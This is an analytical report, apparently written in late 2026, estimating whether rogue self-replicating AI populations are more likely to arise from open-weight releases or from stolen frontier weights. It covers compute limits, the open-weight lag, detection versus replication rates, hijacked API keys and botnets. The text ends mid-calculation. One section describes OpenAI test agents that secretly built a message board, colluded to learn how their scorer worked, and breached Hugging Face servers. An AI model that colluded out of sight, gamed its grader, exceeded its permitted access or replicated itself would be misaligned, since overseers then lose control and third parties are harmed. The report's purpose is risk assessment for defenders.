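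Far fewer were reliably available. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A group of 5,000 could use tools and had an average uptime of 87 percent. These machines would be the most useful to an agent, but most exposed machines run small models. The most common model size, found on 26 percent of machines, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the model files SentinelLABS saw used 4-bit compression. A 14-billion-parameter model compressed this way needs only about 7 gigabytes.

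The survey covered the models people had installed but not how much memory their machines had, so it doesn't show how many could hold a 27-billion-parameter model, which needs about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Some surely could, but hardly any are likely to have the 500 gigabytes that a trillion-parameter model needs. An open Ollama service also lets strangers use the installed model without giving them control of the computer, so an agent might still have to break in before it could install anything else.

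ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) gave a higher count in May, reporting that a newly found flaw could leak data from more than 300,000 Ollama installations. The two counts may use different methods, so the difference does not prove that the number nearly doubled, but the later count suggests that many installations were still publicly accessible.

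Cheap household devices are far more numerous. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) puts the Kimwolf botnet at more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman ran one copy of Gemma4-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 such boxes that cost about $55 each. A botnet of Kimwolf's size could in principle run about 133,000 copies. By the same ratio, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes per copy, and nobody has shown that so many boxes can run one model together.

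Those copies would be extremely slow. The 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to break into a machine and install a copy would need about three days. The worm on Guan and colleagues' network had datacentre GPUs but was still slow compared with ordinary malware. It took about five days to reach half the machines because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

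A population can get more out of its GPUs by using weak machines as outposts, as that worm did. A few stolen copies of a frontier model might likewise direct agents on thousands of ordinary computers. But the more agents depend on each GPU server, the more of them stop when defenders find it. Small models that fit on many machines largely avoid this problem.

### Whether small models will catch up

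The usual reply is that these hardware limits are temporary. Air and colleagues note that their two smaller successful models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, fall below Epoch AI's 40-billion-parameter limit for models that fit on a top consumer GPU. Guan and colleagues expect single-GPU models to get better at writing code, and poor code caused many of their worm's failures. If both trends continue, more existing computers will be able to host a capable agent.

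Zhou and Freeman compare the smallest model that can replicate with the largest model that household devices can hold. The smallest model that can replicate is still too big for these devices. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit, and the models that do fit can do many of the separate steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman project, household devices could hold a model that can replicate around the end of 2026.

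The test probably understates what an agent would need to spread across such devices. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, but the devices accepted connections without a password. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate, much larger server and installed a different model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on each device. Small models that matched GLM-5.2 on this test might still fail against devices with even basic protection, and they would be limited to the speed of the TV boxes they ran on.

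Better small models would increase the risk from open releases more than the risk from theft. Developers publish small models often, and each new one can run on machines that people already own. To run stolen weights on the same machines, a thief would have to steal a small model or compress a large one, and the result would have to be clearly better than the free models. Stolen frontier weights would keep their advantage on tasks that only a large model can do, but a population that relied on those tasks would have to keep finding large servers.

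## How long each origin stays ahead of defenders

The number of machines that agents can take over also depends on how long defenders have had to secure them. The defender head start is how long defenders can use a capability before uncontrolled agents have it. If software companies get a model in April that finds hidden flaws, and anyone can download an equally good one in August, the companies have a four-month head start to find and fix the flaws.

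Defenders' head start over an open-weight model is roughly the open-weight lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Their head start over stolen frontier weights is far shorter, and sometimes they have none.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard was generous, because the open model had to beat the older one in only 5 percent of the resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

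Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

AISI measured the lag only for hacking skills, by comparing release dates. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven, so DeepSeek's lag there falls outside the "4 to 7 months" that AISI gives as its overall finding. The gap had still narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months for most of the year. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its figures probably overstate the lag slightly.

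AISI also warned that these results could not show how soon open models would match the jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence came from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. On a set of flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference could easily be due to chance.

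That is a lag of about four months on a skill that Kimi K3 did not show in government tests in July. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own cyber models. But The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

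The gap looks wider on long attacks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3's position on an Epoch AI index of cyber skills. The research firm Lyptus had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

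Measures of general ability give a similar range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that several major open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind by 3 December. Two estimates can therefore differ because one counts from a model's release and the other from a later date.

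A model that is only slightly behind overall can also be far behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but The Decoder reports that it scored 32 percent on an exploit test on which the leading American models averaged 76 percent. Four to seven months is still a reasonable estimate in December 2026 of the lag in the skills a rogue population would need, and the upper end is more realistic for multi-stage attacks.

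### Turning the lag into repairs

Developers try to use the lag by giving defenders their strongest models first. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders under Project Glasswing. OpenAI does something similar through its Daybreak programme. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* includes a November post in which OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and listed Mozilla and Cisco among the companies already using it.

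Some policy writers call this kind of delay an adaptation buffer. They argue that a dangerous capability will eventually spread, so society should use the delay to become harder to harm.

Glasswing's members have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A paper described in a post on Mediafax compared 13 member companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The members disclosed about 120 percent more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40 percent relative to 26 large companies outside China, so much of the increase may not be due to Mythos. Anthropic also chose the members, which may already have been improving faster than other companies.

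These are counts of flaws that people found or disclosed. Somebody still has to write and ship a fix, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it, which can take a long time. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the worm spread in May 2017, and NotPetya could still use the same flaw in late June.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the length of the lag matters. Suppose defenders need three months to find a flaw and ship a fix, and that the number of exposed machines then halves every two months. With a four-month lag, about 71 percent of the machines are still exposed when an open model can exploit the flaw. With a seven-month lag, 25 percent are. Agents running on a stolen model from the start would find all of them exposed, so a four-month lag would still leave an open model with most of the targets available to a stolen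 one.

Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. The Russian site iXBT reports in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. The model identified which changes were security fixes and built attacks that worked against users who did not have them yet. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

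The attacks also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The model failed against Chrome, even though the researchers spent about $100,000. But where such attacks work, defenders have only a day or two after the change becomes public to deliver an update.

Defenders have more updates to deliver. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical disclosures that strained emergency responders. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, since more people and money are going into repairs. He expects the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

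Defenders with restricted models may not be far ahead of attackers with open ones. Mediafax reports that when the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent. On the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a vendor's test in which two open models matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws planted in web applications, though the closed models did not include the newest flagships.

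Critics of the adaptation buffer doubt that institutions can use a few months well. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

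Delangue's argument applies best to organisations with security staff. A rogue population could avoid them and look for neglected servers and household devices, many of which never get updates. The buffer therefore mostly protects well-maintained software, which is already hard for open models to attack, and does very little for the machines that a small open model could most easily take over.

### When the model is stolen

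Theft can give rogue agents a model's capabilities before defenders have them. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives selected defenders access in April and releases it to everyone in July. If someone steals it in January and its agents get loose in March, the agents have its capabilities a month before the first outside defenders and four months before everyone else. Until April, only the developer could look for the flaws that the stolen model would find, and it might not know that it needed to hurry.

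A recent AISI test gives an idea of what the newest models could add. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a well-protected simulated network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took their target in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a thief could. But a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and the network was much smaller and simpler than most real ones.

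Defences that hold against one generation of models can thus fail against the next, which is when stolen weights would be most valuable. The advantage over freely available models is temporary, however. It lasts for roughly

time until public release + open-weight lag − time before the agents get loose

If someone steals a model six months before its release and open models lag by 4 to 7 months, the thief has a better model than the public for 10 to 13 months. If a state kept its agents under control for a year and then lost them, at most about a month of that lead would remain. An insider who published the weights immediately would preserve nearly all of it, although defenders could then download the model too. Such leaks are rare, but they matter more than that suggests because insiders probably account for a large share of the thefts that end outside anyone's control.

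### What a few months are worth

AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete makes it possible to convert these months into a difference in ability. If that length doubles every D months, a lead of L months multiplies it by

2^(L/D)

AISI's estimate of D was 8 months before it changed to 4.7 months in February 2026, Help Net Security reports. AISI does not know whether the even faster progress of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was a one-off jump, so the table includes a hypothetical doubling time of three months. The table's first two results columns compare a released frontier model with the best open one, and the last two add six months for a model stolen before release.

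| Doubling time | 4 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 10 months ahead | 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 4.9 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 2.5 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |

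A factor of two or three can make a large difference on long tasks. If an open model completes one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, and the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, it would complete a ten-hour task about 11 percent of the time. With AISI's 4.7-month doubling, a released frontier model would complete the ten-hour task 29 to 45 percent of the time, and a model stolen six months before release would complete it 60 to 72 percent of the time. All three would nearly always succeed on a task that takes a few minutes.

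Extra computing power can make up for some of the lag. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it process five times as much text. This 3.4-fold increase is more than a seven-month lead provides at AISI's rate.

Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI puts the price of a full attempt on its simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Agents running on stolen weights could use more computing power too, but each extra attempt would probably cost them more.

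### What could change the lag

If AI speeds up research at the leading companies, the lag could grow considerably. Suppose open models are five months behind when frontier progress doubles in speed, and open developers continue at the old pace. A year later, open models would be where the frontier was three and a half months after the change, so the lag would be eight and a half months. The gap in ability would grow even more. If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months before the change, their lead over open models would grow from tasks about twice as long to tasks about 12 times as long. Defenders would have more time to prepare for open models, and a thief would have more to gain from stealing frontier weights. The example would understate open developers' progress if they could use the same AI tools to speed up their own work.

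Chinese developers may already be slowing down for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting chips have allegedly delayed Zhipu's releases. It suggests that these rules and stronger defences against distillation could lengthen the lag from between three and six months to as much as nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days in November, which suggests that the best Chinese model had not yet fallen further behind, at least in general ability.

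Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights, and the best open models would then come from elsewhere. According to Raschka, the leading American open model on 3 December, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American companies kept publishing at the same pace, losing the Chinese releases would add about three months to the head start. Chinese models already published would remain available.

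If a pause stopped the best closed models from improving while open models were five months behind, open models would catch up in five months. Defenders would still have had each capability for five months before it became freely available, but stolen weights would no longer offer any advantage over open ones.

The lag would shrink if a leading company published a frontier model, or if open developers found a cheaper way to train one. Better harnesses could also shorten it without a new release, because people can add them to models that are already public. Safety testing by open developers has added little to the lag so far. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra tests.

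### Detection against replication

Once agents are loose, defenders have to find and remove them faster than they spread. Air and colleagues compare copying times of 30 to 60 minutes with a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. That median comes from older data on attacks run by people, so it is only a rough guide to how long AI agents would go unnoticed.

If defenders removed half of all copies every 10 days, they would remove about 0.3 percent each hour. If each agent made one attempt an hour and each success added one agent, the population would still grow with only one success in 340 attempts. The success rates assumed earlier for real conditions are much higher, at 3.3 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 8.1 percent for Opus 4.6.

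Defenders don't have to discover every copy separately, though. They can learn from the first alarm what to look for on other machines, and that alarm should come sooner than 10 days because each new copy gives them another chance to notice the population. On the same assumptions, a Qwen population that started with one agent would typically set off its first alarm after nearly three days, when it had about 9 copies, and an Opus population would do so after a day and a half, when it had about 20.

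If defenders could shut down every copy within six hours of the first alarm, they would face about 11 copies of Qwen or 33 of Opus. If they needed three days, they would face about 100 or 7,000. The 7,000 figure assumes that easy targets never run out, and the worm built by Guan and colleagues slowed well before that point. Still, a slow response would let a stolen frontier model spread much further than a small open one.

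To respond quickly, organisations would have to realise they were facing the same population and share what they knew. That should be easier with an open model, because researchers can study it in advance. If the model were unpublished, only its developer could recognise its attacks, and the developer would first have to connect them to its missing weights.

Nobody has tested either kind of agent against a determined security team. Even Zero Energy, which had automated protection, had no people or AI systems responding to alarms. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

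## Routes that join the two origins or bypass both

A rogue population could start on open weights and later switch to stolen ones. It could also start with agents that hold no weights because they run on a company's servers. If such routes are common, comparing open release with theft leaves out part of the risk.

### An open release followed by a theft

The fullest account of how one origin could lead to the other is a fictional scenario, Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, published in May 2025. It branches off from the AI 2027 scenario in mid-2026 and keeps that scenario's invented names for the leading American developer, OpenBrain, and its models, which include Agent-1, Agent-2 and Agent-4.

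In Ånestrand's story, the first model that can replicate without human control appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue agents starts about six months later, when a sufficiently capable model becomes open source. Some people run it with too few safeguards, and others deliberately send out agents with some initial cryptocurrency and instructions to replicate.

By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70 percent try to earn money, 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent are destructive. Most of the copies that earn money still send it to the people who launched them, although nobody can control the copies any longer. Governments go after the most harmful copies first, because removing all of them would mean shutting down most data centres.

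In one scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States responds by letting Agent-2 carry out operations on its own, and China sends out more agents too. Some copies of Agent-2 rent computers from cloud companies. One of these companies, or an employee, notices what is running, extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and it replaces most of the earlier rogue agents. The rogue population reaches about a million, and OpenBrain releases Agent-2 in April.

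The story then becomes much more speculative. By mid-2027 there are 1.7 million rogue agents, and terrorists are using Agent-2 to develop a biological weapon. An engineered pandemic breaks out in August. Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain in October, and its successor eventually negotiates a settlement with a superintelligence that the United States and China build together.

In the scenario, Agent-2 leaks onto the dark web after both governments have deployed agents, rather than directly through China's theft. The leaked copy could be an American one that nobody stole from OpenBrain. The scenario therefore allows for another origin, in which a government deploys a frontier model it is entitled to use and then loses control of it.

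The first wave's growth rate is not especially high. If a thousand agents started at the beginning of July, they would need to double every 18 or 19 days to reach 100,000 by November. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the second wave. At 3.5 agents per H100, the ratio assumed earlier for very large models, a million agents would need about 286,000 H100s, renting for roughly $520 million to $830 million a month. According to a reply to a comment on the *AI 2027* post, apparently from Ånestrand, Agent-2's size would keep the population to a few million at most.

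Ånestrand's companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, describes the agents of mid-2026 as too dumb to matter much. Open release comes first in his story, but most of the danger comes from the stronger models that follow.

### The scenario's dates against events

Enough time has passed to check the part of the scenario set in 2026.

| Event in the scenario | Date in the scenario | Situation in December 2026 |
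|---|---|---|
| A model can replicate without human control | Early 2026 | Partly true, in tests on easy targets |
| An open release starts a wave of rogue agents | Mid-2026 | No known wave |
| About 100,000 rogue agents are running | November 2026 | No public sign of them |
| Governments form teams to hunt rogue agents | Second half of 2026 | Political alarm, but about developers' own test agents |
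| A state steals a frontier model | February 2027 | Not yet due |

The capability arrived roughly on time, at least in easy tests. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by May, Air and colleagues had shown that an open-weight Qwen model could copy itself between machines. The open model came within about three months, sooner than in the scenario, but no wave of rogue agents followed.

In October, Sourbut still classified full escape as hypothetical, and Zhou and Freeman said no full rogue replicator existed yet. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

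It is very unlikely that 100,000 rogue agents were running unnoticed. Even with a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B, they would have needed about 20,000 A100s. Renting those would have cost $15 million to $29 million a month, and if the agents had hijacked them instead, many owners would have noticed.

A few dozen agents would be much easier to miss. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud that tried to get around a map service's protections while looking up the busiest entrance to Chengdu Zoo. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from tests of other companies' models, but only after Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers, had found them. The group thinks other fleets probably remain undiscovered.

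The wave's absence is evidence against Ånestrand's dates but hardly against his order of events, because no theft of a frontier model is publicly known either. Its absence also suggests that a downloadable model that can replicate in a laboratory is not enough to start a population.

### Frontier agents that install open weights

In tests by Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model. An agent like it could use frontier skill to start a population that runs on weights nobody can withdraw.

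The open-weight copies would not have the frontier agents' skill, however. Suppose someone runs 100 frontier agents through a developer's service for 48 hours before the developer bans them. At the success rate assumed earlier for Opus 4.6 in real conditions, 8.1 percent an hour, they would install about 390 open-weight copies, ignoring losses and any copies that those copies make. After the ban, the population's growth would depend on the open model's success rate. At 3.3 percent an hour, the population would grow only if defenders removed a smaller share of the copies each hour.

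A frontier agent would therefore add founders without making the open model better at spreading. The extra founders could still be decisive if the copies cooperate and must reach a critical number.

A frontier agent might also leave instructions behind. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* describes an experiment by Zhou and Freeman in which successive copies of Qwen3.5-9B tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, each with notes on the previous copy's strategies and failures. Notes from a stronger model might let open-weight copies keep some of its skill after a ban. But setting up software is easier than breaking into a defended machine, and notes about a security flaw lose their value once defenders fix it.

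It is easier to classify a population with mixed origins by asking what would have prevented it. In this example, the developer's ban would have ended the population had there been no open weights to install. Without the frontier model, a weaker agent might still have broken into some servers. Most populations of this kind should therefore be classified under open release, even though a closed model starts them.

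If a thief publishes a frontier model's weights and a rogue AI population starts from them, that population counts as a result of theft, even though most people using the weights would have downloaded them rather than stolen them. Stricter rules on publication would not have stopped the thief, but better security might have.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a closed model's answers, is harder to classify. The closed model's developer can ban suspicious accounts or limit each account's queries, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. If the company then publishes the model it trained, anyone can download a model whose abilities came partly from a closed one.

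American accusations in 2026 over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 concern distillation. The model's test scores cannot show how much of its ability, if any, came from American models' answers, because a company could reach the same scores through its own research. Many complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic make distillation by Chinese companies plausible in general, but they do not establish that it happened with Kimi K3. Even if it did, that would not mean Moonshot has the weights of an American model.

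Distillation matters to this comparison mainly because it can shorten the open-weight lag. Suppose the lag would be nine months without distillation and is five months with it. Open-weight agents would then get each new capability four months sooner, and defenders would have four months less to prepare. The population would still start from an open release, but preventing it might depend on how well closed developers police their own services.

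Distillation could also make stolen weights more useful. A thief could query the stolen model without limits and use its answers to train a smaller model that fits on a single GPU. The smaller model would lose some of the original's ability but could run on many more machines, which would remove much of the hardware disadvantage of theft. The thief would still need the skill and computing power to train the smaller model.

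### Agents on stolen accounts

Some agents need neither published nor stolen weights because they can use an AI company's models through an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's account. Anyone who has the key can use the models at the customer's expense, and an agent could in principle keep itself running by finding more keys. Security companies call the hijacking of other people's AI services "LLMjacking".

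TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent known as Skynet, which Symantec found in the summer of 2026 when it tried to use a decoy AI service that Symantec had set up to attract attackers. The agent sent the decoy a full set of instructions, which allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It also had tools to look for more leaked keys and unprotected AI services. Symantec concluded that the agent could use each hijacked service to find and take over the next.

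Skynet's operators set its goals and used it to mine cryptocurrency and steal data, so it was not a rogue population. It resembles the money-making agents in Ånestrand's story, except that it ran on other people's AI services. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests to the decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but did not report how many attackers there were or how many hijackings succeeded. The case shows that people are building agents meant to sustain themselves, but it does not show that such agents replace their losses.

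As with other populations, the number of agents running on stolen keys can grow only if each key leads to more than one new key on average. If a key works for four days on average and an agent finds a new one every three days, each key leads to about 1.3 more, so the population can grow. If companies cancel keys after one day, that number falls to about a third and the population dies out.

An agent that uses someone else's model has to send it instructions, which is how Symantec got Skynet's instructions. Once an AI company recognises an agent's instructions in one account, it can search for them in all its other accounts, an advantage that the owner of a hacked server lacks. Agents could reduce this risk by spreading across several companies, but they would have to keep finding new accounts at each one.

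Unprotected servers that run open models are harder to shut off. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using other people's exposed models to run an automated hacking tool. No single company can close all such servers, because they have different owners. Agents that used them would still depend on open release, since the servers have these models only because developers published them.

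### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The largest known group of agents acting without permission also ran on a company's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills that was supposed to keep them separate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

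Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out the answers by other means but wrongly believed the scorer would reject them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

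The attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply by the end of the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security team got an alert about separate activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and began shutting down the tests.

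OpenAI's technical report says that all work with the main model's family was reported shut down by 23 July, but staff found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. Even though OpenAI owned the system, it took ten days from the alert to stop the last known running version.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test but decided they did not need to stop it. They took the affected system offline on 5 July, which also erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day. The main model had been in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned to look for ways to communicate.

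This group could recruit new members from the test runs that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, but it could not reproduce. The agents did not start working copies of themselves elsewhere. OpenAI supplied nearly all the births in the growth equation, so the group could not continue once OpenAI stopped launching runs.

Still, the incident offers some evidence of how cooperation might help a rogue population. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. On 19 July, agents from another OpenAI model also regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. A group can therefore keep some of its progress after its first members stop running.

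There is no public evidence that any model weights left OpenAI. The company says it quarantined the main model's weights, and it does not mention any loss in its summary. However, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it cannot rule out a later loss of weights.

In early September, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* put the chance of a confirmed loss at 7 percent. That figure excludes undetected or undisclosed losses. No confirmation appears to have followed by December.

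Other developers have had smaller incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation* notes that Meta then found similar cases. Developers' own tests have produced more known unauthorised activity than open release or weight theft, though developers can review those tests more closely than anyone can watch agents elsewhere.

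### Where a hosted population could go

A population running on a company's servers can survive a slow response, but probably not a determined one. OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11 days before the July alert. Agents that wanted to move to other machines would have had ample time to try, if they could find suitable ones.

Agents would have less time to act now if OpenAI's new measures work. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so this result is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack.

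To survive a shutdown with its abilities intact, a frontier agent would need its own weights and a large GPU server to run them. Administrator access to a testing system does not necessarily provide either. The Hugging Face machines that the agents controlled processed datasets, which does not require the hardware a frontier model needs. If the agents did get their weights out, that would be self-exfiltration, and any resulting population would have started from weights taken from a developer without permission.

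The agents could more easily download an open model and install it on other machines. Those copies would survive the shutdown but be weaker than the agents that installed them. The agents would keep more of their ability by moving to stolen accounts at another AI company, but that company could cut them off too.

Household devices may also become a place for rogue AI to hide. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says he would have expected small self-replicating models to become a serious worry around summer 2027, somewhat later than Anthropic expects. Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, expects AI to make botnets cheaper to build rather than create an entirely new threat.

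Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more worried about the frontier models themselves. In September, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. The developer could switch off such a botnet only if the hijacked machines depended on agents running on its own servers.

Any population that lasts without constantly finding new accounts therefore needs weights that no company can switch off. Those weights will nearly always have been published by a developer or stolen, whether by people or by the model itself. The main exception is a government or company that deploys its own model on outside machines and then loses control, as could have happened with the American copies of Agent-2 in Ånestrand's story.

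In August 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the incidents at OpenAI and other developers. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. Such a switch could stop hosted agents, but not open-weight copies that the agents had already installed on other people's computers.

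## Putting the estimate together

One can estimate how likely each origin is by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The estimates here are for a rogue population becoming established within the year starting in December 2026. Every input is an assumption, and some are little more than guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Evidence that limits it |
|---|---|---|
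| Somebody steals frontier weights | 20% | No publicly confirmed break-in since 2023, but states may hide theirs |
| The weights reach someone who lets agents run unowned | 10% | Most thieves have reason to keep control; lone insiders may not |
| The stolen model's agents establish themselves | 50% | High success rates in tests, but none with active defenders |
| Serious attempts with open models | 100 | Nobody has counted them |
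| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 0.2% | No known success so far |

### The simple estimates

For theft, all three steps have to happen:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent

The first input could easily be too low. thezvi reports in *AI #192* that red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. An attacker who can read those messages would still have to steal the weights, but the messages can help them work out who has access to the weights.

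There is even less evidence for the second input. In Ånestrand's *AI 2027* scenario, the cloud company discovers Agent-2 and sells access to it, because reporting it would probably mean confiscation without compensation. That is plausible, but the story includes no estimate of how often a theft would end that way.

For open release, the calculation starts from the chance that every attempt fails. A serious attempt here means that someone launches agents that try to spread to real machines, and then cannot or will not stop them. Each attempt fails 99.8 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one success in a hundred is

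1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

On these figures, open release is 18 times as likely as theft to start a rogue population.

### Attempts that fail together

The 18 percent is too high because the attempts are not independent. They use the same few published models against the same internet. If those models are below the growth threshold, every population that people start with them will shrink, however many attempts they make.

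Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the year's open models are above the threshold. To keep the average at 0.2 percent, each attempt must succeed 1 percent of the time if they are above it and never if they are below. The chance of at least one success is then

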